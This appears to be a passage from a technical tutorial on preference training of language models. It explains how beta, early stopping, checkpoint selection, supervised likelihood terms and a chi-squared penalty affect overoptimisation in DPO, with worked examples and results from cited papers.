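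This also explains why beta and the stopping point have to be chosen together. Cutting beta from 0.1 to 0.01 means the same gap corresponds to ten times the shift in log-odds. With plain gradient descent, a smaller beta also makes each step smaller, but optimisers such as RMSProp, which Rafailov and colleagues used, largely undo this by rescaling the gradient by its recent size. A small beta still delays the point at which a pair's weight fades, which leaves more room for the policy to drift.

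### Similar pairs go wrong first

All pairs share one stopping time, but some need a different one from others. Fisch and colleagues show why with a bag-of-words model, which gives each word a single score and computes a response's probability as the product of its words' probabilities, regardless of their order. They start with all words equally likely and train on one pair of equally long responses.

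Each DPO step raises the score of a word in proportion to how much more often it occurs in the chosen response than in the rejected one. The scores of words that are equally common in both stay unchanged. If the chosen response is "rain fell at noon" and the rejected one is "rain fell at dusk", training raises the score of "noon" and lowers that of "dusk". As "noon" takes up more of the total probability, "rain", "fell" and "at" become less likely.

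Fisch and colleagues prove two results about this model. Proposition 2 shows that an upper bound on the chosen response's probability never rises during training. Proposition 3 shows that the chosen response becomes less likely relative to a response that just repeats the most favoured word, here "noon noon noon noon". This happens fastest when the two responses in the pair are nearly the same.

The probability can rise at first even while its upper bound falls. The table works through the example with a vocabulary of 100 words and beta at 0.1. It gives training time in multiples of the time at which "rain fell at noon" is most likely. The last column comes from a separate run on a different pair, whose rejected response, "we saw no sun", shares no words with the chosen one.

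| Training time | DPO loss, similar pair | Log-probability of chosen, similar pair | Probability of "noon noon noon noon", similar pair | Log-probability of chosen, distinct pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | −18.4 | Almost 0 | −18.4 |
| 1 | 0.40 | −16.0 | 0.4% | −10.5 |
| 2 | 0.27 | −18.6 | 38% | −8.3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | −27.0 | 95% | −6.9 |

For the similar pair, the chosen response gains probability at first, but falls below its starting level by time 2 and has almost no probability left by time 4. The loss improves throughout. For the distinct pair, the chosen response keeps gaining until it approaches its ceiling of −5.5. Stopping at time 1 is right for the similar pair but leaves the distinct pair well short of what training could achieve, while stopping at time 4 ruins the similar pair. Fisch and colleagues conclude that early stopping has to trade one kind of error against the other.

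A real language model predicts each word from the words before it, so it won't collapse into repetition this easily. The conflict over stopping times should still occur wherever a data set mixes near-identical pairs with very different ones.

### Setting beta

Liu and colleagues varied beta while training two 7B models on 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They measured quality with AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with its own. They used the version that corrects for GPT-4's preference for long answers. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the implicit reward ranks the chosen response higher.

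| Beta | Mistral score | Mistral accuracy | Tulu 2 score | Tulu 2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 7.57 | 50.0% | 8.50 | 50.0% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 71.8% | 9.38 | 77.3% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 74.4% | 9.96 | 77.8% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 74.6% | 10.46 | 76.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 75.1% | 7.86 | 75.8% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 76.6% | Degenerate | 75.0% |

Both models scored best with beta well below the usual 0.1, but halving Tulu 2's best value made the model worse than its reference model, and halving it again made the model unusable. Each score rests on 804 prompts, so differences of about a point may be noise. Liu and colleagues picked their checkpoints by validation loss, which may have favoured late ones. Stopping earlier might have rescued some of the runs with a small beta.

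The learning rate matters as well. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6B to 14B, across a grid of learning rates and betas. For the 4B model, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart, which means the best model would win about 84.5% of direct comparisons with the worst. The worst settings made the policy worse than its SFT checkpoint.

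Mahadik and colleagues found that good settings did not carry over reliably. The best beta on their main data set was 0.01 at every model size, but this was the lowest value they tried, so the true optimum may be lower. When they applied the settings chosen there to UltraFeedback, the 8B and 14B models got the worst result in the shared grid. They recommend treating settings from another model or data set as the starting point for a small new search.

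The best beta also depends on how reliable the labels are. Fisch and colleagues trained on sets of pairs that varied in how strongly they favoured longer summaries, and scored the results with an oracle reward that favoured length. The more the pairs favoured long summaries, as the oracle did, the smaller the best beta was, while a larger beta worked better when the pairs favoured short ones. A developer can't directly observe how reliable the labels are without a judge that is independent of them.

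A search does not have to train every candidate to the end. Mahadik and colleagues compared the ranking of settings after about 30% of training with the final ranking and found rank correlations between 0.63 and 0.90. The correlation was lowest for the 14B model. With nine candidates, running all of them to 30% and finishing only the best two takes the equivalent of 4.1 full runs instead of 9. Mahadik and colleagues advise using short runs to narrow the set of candidates, not as a universal stopping rule.

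### Choosing a checkpoint

Before the run starts, the developer should set aside prompts that appear nowhere in the training pairs and choose a judge that did not label those pairs. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 both scored the UltraFeedback pairs and judged the results, so a policy that learned GPT-4's idiosyncratic preferences would have looked better. For chat models, Mahadik and colleagues recommend using several chat benchmarks and checking for lost abilities elsewhere. The choice of evaluation matters because, for their 4B model, the best learning rate for chat quality was a fifth of the best one for fixed tests of knowledge and reasoning.

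Checkpoints should be closer together early in the run. Since a pair's gap grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, saving at 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80% of the first epoch covers the range better than five equal intervals. Longer runs can add a checkpoint at the end of each epoch. The developer then samples answers from every checkpoint on the same prompts, has the judge compare them in random order, and keeps the winner. Keeping the saved checkpoint is safer than rerunning training with a shorter schedule, which would decay the learning rate at a different time and produce a different model.

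The cheaper signals in the training log are unreliable guides to the best checkpoint:

- Preference accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate for DPO in the summarisation experiments of Rafailov and colleagues. In the beta sweep above, Tulu 2 still ranked 75% of held-out pairs correctly when its answers had degenerated.
- Training loss showed no strong relationship with win rate in the summarisation experiments either.
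- Validation loss is little better. When Mahadik and colleagues picked the setting with the lowest validation loss, its chat quality was on average 62% of the way from the best setting to the worst. Barla and colleagues found that stopping DPO at the lowest evaluation loss picks a suboptimal checkpoint.
- The log-probability of chosen responses gives the alarm too early. In the summarisation runs, the win rate first rose as this log-probability fell, and dropped only later.

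Barla and colleagues conclude that early stopping is not an effective remedy, but they tested only stopping by loss. Their curves rise before they fall, so a judge that compared the checkpoints could have picked one near the peak.

If two checkpoints have nearly the same win rate, the one with the lower KL divergence on sampled responses is the safer choice. Average response length is an easily measured warning sign, but it is not sufficient, because Rafailov and colleagues still saw overoptimisation after adding a length penalty to DPO.

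### What stopping costs and cannot promise

Evaluation accounts for most of the extra compute. Mahadik and colleagues used about 8,450 GPU-hours for training and 3,400 for evaluation, so evaluation added 40% to the training compute. They ran eleven benchmarks with two judge models, but a single project can manage with less. The two judges ranked settings almost identically for models of 1.7B parameters and above but disagreed at 0.6B, so tiny models are poor stand-ins for larger ones when choosing settings to save compute.

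Picking the best of several checkpoints also inflates its measured score. With 256 prompts and a true win rate of 50%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points. If five checkpoints were equally good and their errors independent, the highest measured win rate would be about 3.6 points too high on average. With seven betas and five checkpoints each, it would be about 6.6 points too high. The real inflation is smaller because checkpoints that answer the same prompts share some of their errors. Scoring the winner on a second set of prompts, used only for that purpose, removes the inflation. Random variation between training runs is a separate problem, which Mahadik and colleagues could not measure because they trained each setting only once.

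None of these papers proves a general guarantee for early stopping in DPO. Stopping early limits how far the parameters move, but even a small move can multiply the probability of a response that the reference model almost never gives.

In the four-response example, even a perfectly timed stop might do no better than the best beta. If training passed through the same policies as gradually lowering beta does, every checkpoint would match the policy for some value of beta. None of those policies scores as well as always giving the decent response.

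## Adding a supervised likelihood term to the preference loss

DPO's loss can keep falling while both responses in a pair become less likely, and setting beta and picking a checkpoint do not fix this. Adding an SFT term penalises the model for making chosen responses less likely. Liu and colleagues analyse this combination in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* and call it regularized preference optimization (RPO).

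### The combined loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \lambda\beta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The baseline policy π_base supplies the responses that the model should imitate, usually the chosen responses in the data. The number λ sets how strongly the model imitates them.

In the worked DPO example, the loss on a pair of summaries was 0.313 whether the chosen summary's log-probability rose to −38 or fell to −47. With beta at 0.1 and λ at 0.2, the SFT term adds 0.76 in the first case and 0.94 in the second, so the combined loss is lower for the policy that made the chosen summary more likely.

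The DPO loss already requires the log-probability of the chosen response, so adding a supervised term to imitate that response takes one more line of code and, as Liu and colleagues point out, no additional computation.

Implementations differ in how they scale the term. The formula above uses the log-probability of the whole response. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) divide it by the number of tokens, |y|, and multiply the result by a coefficient α, which corresponds to λ = α/(β|y|). Their settings of α = 1 and β = 0.1 give λ = 0.05 for a 200-token response. Copying α = 1 into code that doesn't divide by length would make the term 200 times stronger for that response.

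### Imitating the reference model is a forward-KL penalty

The policy can also imitate samples from the reference model, which is how Huang and colleagues write the SFT term. The average then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big) + H(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

H(π_ref), the entropy of the reference model, doesn't change during training, so the SFT term penalises the forward KL divergence up to a constant. The forward KL divergence averages the log-ratio over the reference model's responses. DPO is derived from an objective that penalises the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the policy's responses.

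Forward KL strongly penalises a policy for abandoning responses that the reference model often gives. It hardly depends on where the probability goes instead. Suppose a policy moves 10% of its probability onto one rare response and scales down everything else by a tenth:

| Reference probability of the rare response | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.11 | 1.06 | 10,000 |
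| One in a billion | 0.11 | 1.75 | 10,000,000 |

The SFT term is a poor measure of how far the policy has shifted toward responses that no annotator judged. It limits this shift indirectly, by keeping probability on responses in the training data, which leaves less for others.

Sampling from the reference model requires one round of generation before training and extra computation on those samples during training. If the reference model generated both responses in every pair, as the theory assumes, the existing responses can serve as the samples. Applying the SFT term to both the chosen and rejected responses then gives an unbiased estimate of the forward-KL penalty.

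### Beta rescales the gradient and the SFT term turns it

Let w be a pair's weight in the DPO gradient, and let g_w and g_l again be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. If the policy imitates chosen responses, a gradient step on one pair moves the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\big[(w + \lambda)\, g_w - w\, g_l\big]$$

Without the SFT term, this direction is always g_w − g_l. Liu and colleagues stress that changing beta changes the step's length but not its direction. This holds for each pair separately, but beta also changes the relative weights of different pairs, so it can change the direction of a batch's total gradient.

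The difference matters when the two gradients are nearly parallel. The table uses the earlier example of likelihood displacement, with a cosine of 0.9 between the gradients. It lists the relative change in each log-probability, with the chosen response first.

| Implicit reward gap | Pair weight w | λ = 0 | λ = 0.005 | λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −4.0, −18.0 | −3.5, −17.5 | +1.0, −12.6 |
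| 2.2 | 0.10 | −0.8, −3.6 | −0.3, −3.1 | +4.2, +1.8 |
| 2.9 | 0.05 | −0.4, −1.8 | +0.1, −1.3 | +4.6, +3.6 |

With λ at 0.005, the value Liu and colleagues used for their chat models, the chosen response still loses probability until the gap is about 2.7. With λ at 0.05, it gains probability from the start, but later the rejected response does too. The preference part of the gradient shrinks as the gap grows while the imitation part does not, so an imitation term that is moderate at the start of a run can dominate at the end.

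An SFT term can help on pairs where the reference model prefers the rejected response. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, observe that DPO reduces the weight of such pairs too soon, because it measures progress relative to the reference model. In their example, beta is 1 and the reference model favours the rejected response by 3 in log-odds. When the policy still favours that response by 1, the pair's weight has already fallen to 0.12. Even with a reference model that had already been through preference training, they found that it preferred the rejected response in about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs. An SFT term keeps raising the probability of the chosen response on these pairs, although it doesn't guarantee that the policy will end up ranking the two correctly.

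### DPO-Positive: a penalty with a threshold

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024), in *Smaug*, address the same problem with a one-sided penalty. Their method, DPO-Positive, replaces the loss on a pair with

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\Delta - c\,\beta \max\!\left(0,\; \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right)\right)$$

Here Δ is the implicit reward gap and c sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the chosen response is at least as likely as under the reference model. In the pair of summaries, the policy that raised the chosen log-probability to −38 still has a loss of 0.313. For the policy that lowered it to −47, setting c to 5 raises the loss to 1.70.

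While DPO-Positive's penalty is active, the gradient direction is βw′[(1 + c)g_w − g_l], where w′ is the pair's weight under the new loss. The balance between raising the chosen response and lowering the rejected one therefore stays fixed, whereas with an SFT term it shifts towards imitation during training. The penalty also switches off once the chosen response regains its reference probability. This makes DPO-Positive a more targeted fix for likelihood displacement, but after that point the loss does not favour the chosen response over unseen ones.

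### Three responses and one label

Liu and colleagues illustrate the benefit of the SFT term with one prompt, three possible responses and a single preference pair. The true rewards of responses a, b and c are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, so its expected true reward is 0.675. The annotator preferred a to b, and nobody judged c.

This is a small example of DPO's degeneracy. Any policy that gives b zero probability and a nonzero probability minimises the loss. One such policy gives all the probability to a. Another splits it equally between a and c, and its true quality of 0.5 is lower than the reference model's.

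Adding −λβ log π(a) to the loss leaves only one minimum for any positive λ. That minimum puts all the probability on a, giving a true quality of 1.

Imitating the reference model has a different result. For one prompt and a policy free to take any form, setting the derivative of the combined loss to zero gives

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y) + \frac{s(y)}{\lambda}$$

To find s(y), add up the weights w of the pairs in which y was the chosen response, subtract the weights of those in which it was the rejected one, and divide by the total number of pairs. A response that appears in no pair has an s of zero, so it keeps exactly its baseline probability. With beta at 0.1, the solutions are:

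| What the policy imitates | a | b | c | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response, any positive λ | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Reference model, λ = 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Reference model, λ = 1 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| Reference model, λ = 10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

Both versions keep probability from flowing to c, but only imitating the reference model keeps the implicit reward gap finite. The policy then has to leave some probability on the rejected response, because the reference model sometimes gives it. When the policy imitates the chosen response instead, the gap still goes to infinity, as it does in DPO, and the optimum is to give that response every time.

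This makes imitating the chosen response more vulnerable to a bad label. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the annotator has a 38% chance of preferring b to a. If the annotator does prefer b, the same SFT term would put all the probability on b, whose true quality is 0.5.

### How pessimism leads to an SFT term

Developers added SFT terms before anyone had a theory of why they should reduce overoptimisation. Liu and colleagues derive the term from pessimism, starting with an algorithm that values every policy under an unfavourable reward function:

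$$\max_{\pi} \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \Big\{ \lambda \big( \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \big) + \mathcal{L}(r) \Big\}$$

Here 𝓡 is the set of candidate reward functions, and 𝓛(r) is the Bradley-Terry loss of r on the preference pairs. The inner minimum selects a reward function that fits the pairs well but gives the policy little advantage over the baseline. Changing the reward where the pairs determine it would raise 𝓛(r) too much, but the reward for unjudged responses can be as low as 𝓡 allows, so a policy that relies on them gets a low value. The baseline's reward is subtracted because comparisons determine only differences in reward.

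As written, the algorithm would have to search over reward functions for every policy it considered. Four steps turn it into an ordinary loss:

1. Swap the order, so that the minimum over reward functions is on the outside and the maximum over policies on the inside. A minimax theorem from 1953 permits this if 𝓡 meets certain conditions, of which convexity is the important one.
2. Solve the inner maximum. For a fixed r, it is the RLHF objective, whose solution is the reweighted reference model π_r from the derivation of DPO. Its value is β log Z_r, where Z_r is the normalising constant.
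3. What remains is a minimum over r of λ E_base[−r + β log Z_r] + 𝓛(r). Substitute r = β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z_r, as DPO does.
4. The two copies of β log Z_r cancel. The first part becomes −λβ E_base[log π_r] plus a constant, which is the SFT term, and 𝓛(r) becomes the DPO loss.

Because of the KL penalty in the original problem, each reward function has only one best policy. Liu and colleagues use this to prove that the policy from the swapped problem also solves the original one. Fisch and colleagues use a different approach to show a related result, that maximising the worst case over a family of reward models amounts to adding a KL term to their training objective.

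### What the theorem promises

For any comparison policy π\*, Liu and colleagues prove that the output of the original max-min algorithm satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) \le \frac{\sqrt{6}\,(1+e^{R})^2\,(C^2+1)\,\iota + 4\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{4\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \iota = \sqrt{\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)}$$

Here n is the number of pairs, and 𝒩 is the number of functions needed to approximate every member of 𝓡 closely. Ignoring constants and the KL term, the shortfall is of order C² times the square root of the ratio of 𝓡's complexity to n. This is a single-policy guarantee because C measures how well the data cover π\*.

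Their coefficient C differs from the coverage coefficient defined earlier. For each candidate reward function, they take its average error in comparing π\* with the baseline and divide it by its root-mean-square error on the kind of pairs in the data. C is the largest such ratio. It can be small even for a policy that produces unusual responses, if every reward function in 𝓡 that fits the data also scores those responses correctly.

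A reward function with error Δ on the data can mislead the learner about π\* by at most CΔ, but it also fits the pairs worse by an amount that grows with Δ². The proof uses this to limit the harm from a misleading reward to a multiple of λC². Random variation in the sample adds a term proportional to 1/(λn). Setting λ in proportion to 1/√n balances the two terms, so in theory imitation should weaken as the data set grows. If the developer knew C, also scaling λ by 1/C would make the bound grow with C instead of C².

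The theorem assumes that people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that 𝓡 contains the true reward function, and that all rewards lie between 0 and R. The data must also cover the baseline distribution, as they do when the baseline is the distribution of chosen responses. A corollary extends the guarantee to new prompts if the training prompts cover them well.

The bound is useful for identifying which kind of coverage matters, but it is a weak numerical guarantee. The factor (1 + e^R)² is about 14 when R is 1 and about 22,000 when R is 5. Even with R = 1, C = 1 and log(𝒩/δ) at only 100, getting the bound below 0.1 requires nearly three million pairs.

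### The guarantee needs a convex class

Huang and colleagues object to swapping the maximum and minimum, which requires, roughly, that the average of any two candidate reward functions is also a candidate. In terms of policies, a model that can represent two distributions must also be able to represent their normalised geometric mean. Linear models meet this condition, but a neural network of fixed size generally doesn't, because averaging the outputs of two networks usually takes a larger network.

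Their Proposition A.1 shows that without convexity, the lower bounds on plain DPO's shortfall can still hold whatever the weight on the SFT term, as they do on the two-prompt problem described earlier. In the proof, the bound is 1/16 for a small beta and 0.043 divided by log n for a larger one. The second bound is 0.006 at n = 1,000, but it shrinks very slowly as the dataset grows.

In the four-response example, the SFT term doesn't help because it is the same for both candidate policies. The two candidate reward functions fit the pairs equally well, and with beta at 0.1 they lead to policies that differ only in whether they give the rare good response or the rare bad one 93.7% of the time. The reference model gives each of these responses a probability of 5%, so swapping their probabilities leaves the average log-probability unchanged, and the SFT term is 5.08 for both policies. Imitating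 the chosen responses doesn't favour either policy, because those responses are all decent or worthless ones, and both policies assign them the same probabilities.

The failure can also occur without an exact tie. Suppose the reference model gives the good response 6% and the bad one 4%, and again neither appears in the data. The SFT term is then 5.15 for the right policy and 4.97 for the wrong one, so the learner picks the wrong policy for any positive λ. The term favours the reward function that implies less improvement over the baseline, and the implied improvement is smaller when the policy concentrates on the rarer response. If the two percentages were reversed, the learner would pick the right policy.

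Convexity repairs the original example. If the learner may also use any weighted average of the two reward functions, the SFT term selects the equal mixture, which rates both rare responses at 0.5. The corresponding policies compare as follows:

| Candidate rewards | Decent | Good | Bad | Worthless | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two functions, wrong one selected | 0.063 | 0.000 | 0.937 | 0.000 | 0.03 |
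| Both functions and all their averages | 0.830 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.004 | 0.50 |

The original max-min problem gives the second policy even with only two reward functions, because its policy can be any distribution. The swapped problem has to return the best policy for one of the two reward functions, and neither of those policies is cautious.

It is unclear how much this matters for language models. A large network can represent far more than two policies, including many cautious ones, so it is much less restricted than the learner in the example. But a policy class rich enough to be nearly convex also has a very large 𝒩, which makes the bound uninformative. The theorem gives a reason to try an SFT term, but the counterexample shows that no weight makes the term safe in every setting, so experiments are needed to determine whether it helps.

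### Tests on chat models

Liu and colleagues followed the recipes for two open Zephyr chat models of about 7 billion parameters, adding an SFT term on the chosen responses and leaving the other settings unchanged. One model starts from Mistral and trains on UltraFeedback, and the other starts from Gemma and trains on a smaller mixture of preference data. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades answers to two-turn questions on a scale of 1 to 10. The AlpacaEval 2 figures correct for response length.

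| | Mistral: reference | Mistral: DPO | Mistral: RPO | Gemma: reference | Gemma: DPO | Gemma: RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 5.09 | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.27 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 7.19% | 21.15% | 23.28% | 8.35% | 15.36% | 15.51% |
| Wins against reference | – | 77.3% | 79.0% | – | 67.3% | 71.7% |

RPO outperformed DPO with both models, but the gains were small. On held-out prompts, GPT-4 preferred RPO to DPO 56% of the time for the Mistral model and 54% for the Gemma model. With 150 comparisons each, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so neither result on its own rules out chance. Liu and colleagues also tuned λ for RPO but kept DPO at its recommended settings. Tuning beta might have improved DPO by as much.

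The log-probabilities of the chosen responses were notably higher with RPO than with DPO. This confirms that the supervised term raises these probabilities, as its formula implies. It is weaker evidence that the term reduces overoptimisation, because the likelihood of chosen responses is a poor guide to quality.

A separate test on the Gemma model used the per-token version with a coefficient of 0.2. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, RPO scored 49.9% and DPO scored 45.3%, no better than the reference model's 45.4%. RPO also gained 3.4 points on the easier part of a science test. It scored 0.2 points below DPO on the harder part and the same as DPO on a basic programming test.

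### Stronger evidence from mathematics

Pang and colleagues obtained a much larger gain. They sampled 30 worked solutions to each GSM8K training problem from Llama 2 70B Chat and checked the final answers. They then built 55,000 to 60,000 pairs, each with a correct solution as the chosen response and an incorrect one as the rejected response. The table compares methods after one round of training.

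| Training | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.6% |
| DPO | 61.8% |
| SFT on chosen solutions | 65.2% |
| SFT on chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3% |
| DPO with a likelihood term | 73.1% |

Neither loss alone accounts for the result. Running SFT first and DPO afterwards was worse than SFT by itself, so the two losses had to be applied at the same time. The changes in log-probability during training may explain this. Plain DPO made the correct solutions less likely, especially after an initial round of SFT, while SFT alone raised the probability of the incorrect solutions almost as much as that of the correct ones. The combined loss made the correct solutions more likely and the incorrect ones less likely.

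Three further rounds, each using new solutions from the latest model, raised accuracy to 81.6%. Those rounds are not strictly offline training, but the comparison in the table is. The researchers scored answers by exact match, so the comparison also avoids the common weakness of relying on a model as judge.

The conditions were unusually favourable to imitation. The model itself wrote nearly all the chosen solutions, so imitating them didn't pull it towards another model's style. Each chosen solution also reached the right answer, whereas a chosen response in a chat data set is only the better of two responses.

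In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), DPO lowered the average score of Mistral-7B-Instruct by 2.8 points across seven tests of knowledge and common sense. In the same experiments, a model trained with DPO and an SFT term scored 3.9 points above its reference model, but this doesn't show how much of the gain came from the SFT term. *Reg-DPO* (2025) reports that plain DPO made a video generator steadily worse and sometimes caused it to collapse, while increasing the weight of an SFT term steadily improved it.

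Keeping the chosen responses likely does not preserve the model's abilities on other tasks. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) studies DPO with length normalisation and an SFT term. The implicit reward of the chosen responses stayed flat, so the term worked as intended, but the model still got worse at tasks that its training did not target.

### When imitation holds a model back

A preference label shows only that one response was preferred to another, so the chosen response may still be poor. DPO learns from the difference between the two, while an SFT term raises the probability of the whole chosen response, including any errors and padding it shares with the rejected one. If both responses came from models weaker than the policy, imitating the chosen one pulls the policy towards their level.

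In the four-response example, suppose the reference model writes both responses in each pair and annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model. The chosen responses then have an average true reward of 0.34, compared with 0.30 for the reference model and 0.5 for always giving the decent response. A policy that imitated the chosen responses perfectly would gain only a fifth of the possible improvement, because label noise often results in the worse response being chosen and because one response is chosen even when both are bad.

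The weight λ must therefore be large enough to keep chosen responses from losing probability, but small enough that training doesn't become ordinary SFT. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that no weight does both. In its analysis, a weight that fully corrects DPO's tendency to lower the probability of chosen responses also makes the likelihood term dominate the update. At a coefficient of 10, the combined loss took on an extreme shape.

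That conclusion doesn't hold in general, since Pang and colleagues found a weight at which the combined loss clearly outperformed either term alone. Judging from the gradient table, the two terms probably conflict most when the responses in a pair are similar, because raising the likelihood of one also raises that of the other. The conflict also grows over a long run as the preference gradient shrinks. Stopping early and using a small λ are therefore complementary.

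### Choosing the weight

A search over λ should include zero, and plain DPO should get as many trial runs over beta as the combined loss gets over λ. Reasonable starting values are 0.005, which roughly matches Liu and colleagues' setting for chat, and 0.05, which roughly matches Pang and colleagues' setting for mathematics. The best value depends on the quality of the chosen responses, so verified solutions can support a larger weight than chat replies from a mixture of older models.

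The log-probabilities recorded during training help show whether the weight is in a useful range. If the chosen log-probability falls as fast as under plain DPO, the term is too weak to matter. If the chosen and rejected log-probabilities rise together, imitation is overriding the preference signal. The large gain on GSM8K came with a rising chosen log-probability and a falling rejected one.

The log can't show whether the chosen responses are good enough to imitate, so before training, a developer can have a trusted judge compare a few hundred of them with the reference model's own answers to the same prompts. If the reference model usually wins, imitating the chosen responses will tend to make it worse. The developer can avoid this by imitating the reference model's samples instead, or by filtering the SFT examples while keeping all the pairs for the DPO loss.

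## Replacing the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty

An SFT term adds a second loss to DPO but leaves DPO's weak KL penalty unchanged. Huang and colleagues instead strengthen the penalty, in a method called chi-squared preference optimisation (chi-PO). Chi-PO has a single-policy guarantee that doesn't need the convexity assumption used in the guarantee for the SFT term.

### One changed line

Let z be the ratio π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) for a response. DPO's implicit reward is β log z. Chi-PO's is β(z + log z), so the loss becomes

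$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi\mathrm{PO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}_{2R}\big[\beta\,\phi(z_w) - \beta\,\phi(z_l)\big]\Big)\Big], \qquad \phi(z) = z + \log z$$

Here z_w and z_l are the ratios for the chosen and rejected responses, and R is the largest possible reward. The clip keeps the gap within the range −2R to 2R. True rewards lie between 0 and R, so the clip never cuts off a correct gap. DPO code already computes log z for both responses, so the change adds only one exponential for each. Memory use and training time stay practically the same.

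For the pair of summaries in the worked DPO example, Chi-PO lets the policy fit the label without moving as far. With beta at 0.1, DPO reached a loss of 0.313 when the chosen summary's log-probability had risen by 4 and the rejected one's had fallen by 6. With the same fall for the rejected summary, Chi-PO reaches that loss when the chosen summary's log-probability has risen by only 1.07, because z is then 2.9 and adds directly to the gap.

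The new term also changes the direction of the gradient. With the pair's weight w and the log-probability gradients g_w and g_l as before, a step on one pair moves the parameters along

$$\beta w\big[(z_w + 1)\, g_w - (z_l + 1)\, g_l\big]$$

At the start both ratios are 1, and the update has the same direction as DPO's. So in the earlier likelihood displacement case, where the cosine between the gradients was 0.9, both responses lose probability at first. But the rejected response loses it faster, so its coefficient shrinks faster. If the gradients stay constant, the chosen response starts to recover after losing about 5% of its probability.

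This protection disappears if both ratios are already tiny, because z + log z is then almost equal to log z. The policy that lowered the chosen summary to −47 and the rejected one to −55 has a loss of 0.313 under both chi-PO and DPO.

### Where the extra term comes from

Both penalties are f-divergences, which average some convex function f of the ratio z over the reference model's responses. KL uses f(z) = z log z. The chi-squared divergence uses f(z) = ½(z − 1)². For any smooth f, the policy that maximises expected reward minus β times the divergence satisfies

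$$r(x,y) = \beta f'(z) + Z(x)$$

on every response to which it gives some probability. This generalises the second step of DPO's derivation, and the prompt-dependent constant Z(x) again cancels within a pair. The derivative is log z + 1 for KL and z − 1 for chi-squared. Adding the two gives z + log z, so chi-PO is what DPO becomes when the penalty is the sum of the two divergences.

The KL part stays because the optimal policy under a pure chi-squared penalty can give a response a probability of exactly zero, which would break the derivation. In the four-response example with beta at 0.1, the optimal policy for the learned rewards under a pure chi-squared penalty puts 68% of the probability on the decent response, 32% on the bad one and nothing on the other two. The policy would be identical if the worthless response had a reward of −10 instead of 0, so that reward can't be recovered from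 the policy. A loss written in terms of policies requires the reward to be recoverable. Since log z goes to minus infinity as z goes to zero, adding any amount of KL keeps every probability above zero and makes the reward recoverable.

Huang and colleagues prove essentially the same guarantee for φ(z) = z + γ log z with any weight γ in (0, 1] on the KL term. They caution that γ may matter more in practice than their bound suggests, because it affects how large the implicit rewards become and which policies the model has to represent.

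### A penalty in the units of reward error

The coverage coefficient C equals 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence, and it is also the factor in the earlier Cauchy-Schwarz bound on reward error away from the data. A chi-squared penalty therefore discourages a policy from increasing the quantity that makes its learned reward unreliable.

The choice of penalty makes little difference for small changes to the policy. A policy that makes half of all responses 10% more likely and the other half 10% less likely has a divergence of 0.005 under either measure. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) likewise finds the difference between the two well controlled when the policy class rules out large deviations. But the earlier example, which moves 10% of the probability onto a one-in-a-million response, has a KL divergence of 1.06 and a chi-squared divergence of about 5,000.

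The two penalties therefore put very different limits on the ratio z. The ratios average 1 over the reference model's responses, so at least one response has z ≤ 1 and φ(z) ≤ 1. At the optimum, φ(z) for any other response is at most R/β higher, so it cannot exceed 1 + R/β. When z is above 1, log z is positive and z is less than φ(z), so the largest ratio is also at most 1 + R/β. The same argument for KL bounds log z instead of z, so the largest ratio is at most exp(R/β).

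| R/β | Largest ratio, chi-PO | Largest ratio, KL alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 6 | 148 |
| 10 | 11 | 22,000 |
| 20 | 21 | 490 million |

If a policy's ratios never exceed 11, it can be imitated by sampling from the reference model and keeping, on average, one response in 11. Chi-PO with R/β at 10 can't be more selective than that. The KL penalty at the same setting allows a policy that keeps one response in 22,000, which is too selective to check with a data set of ordinary size.

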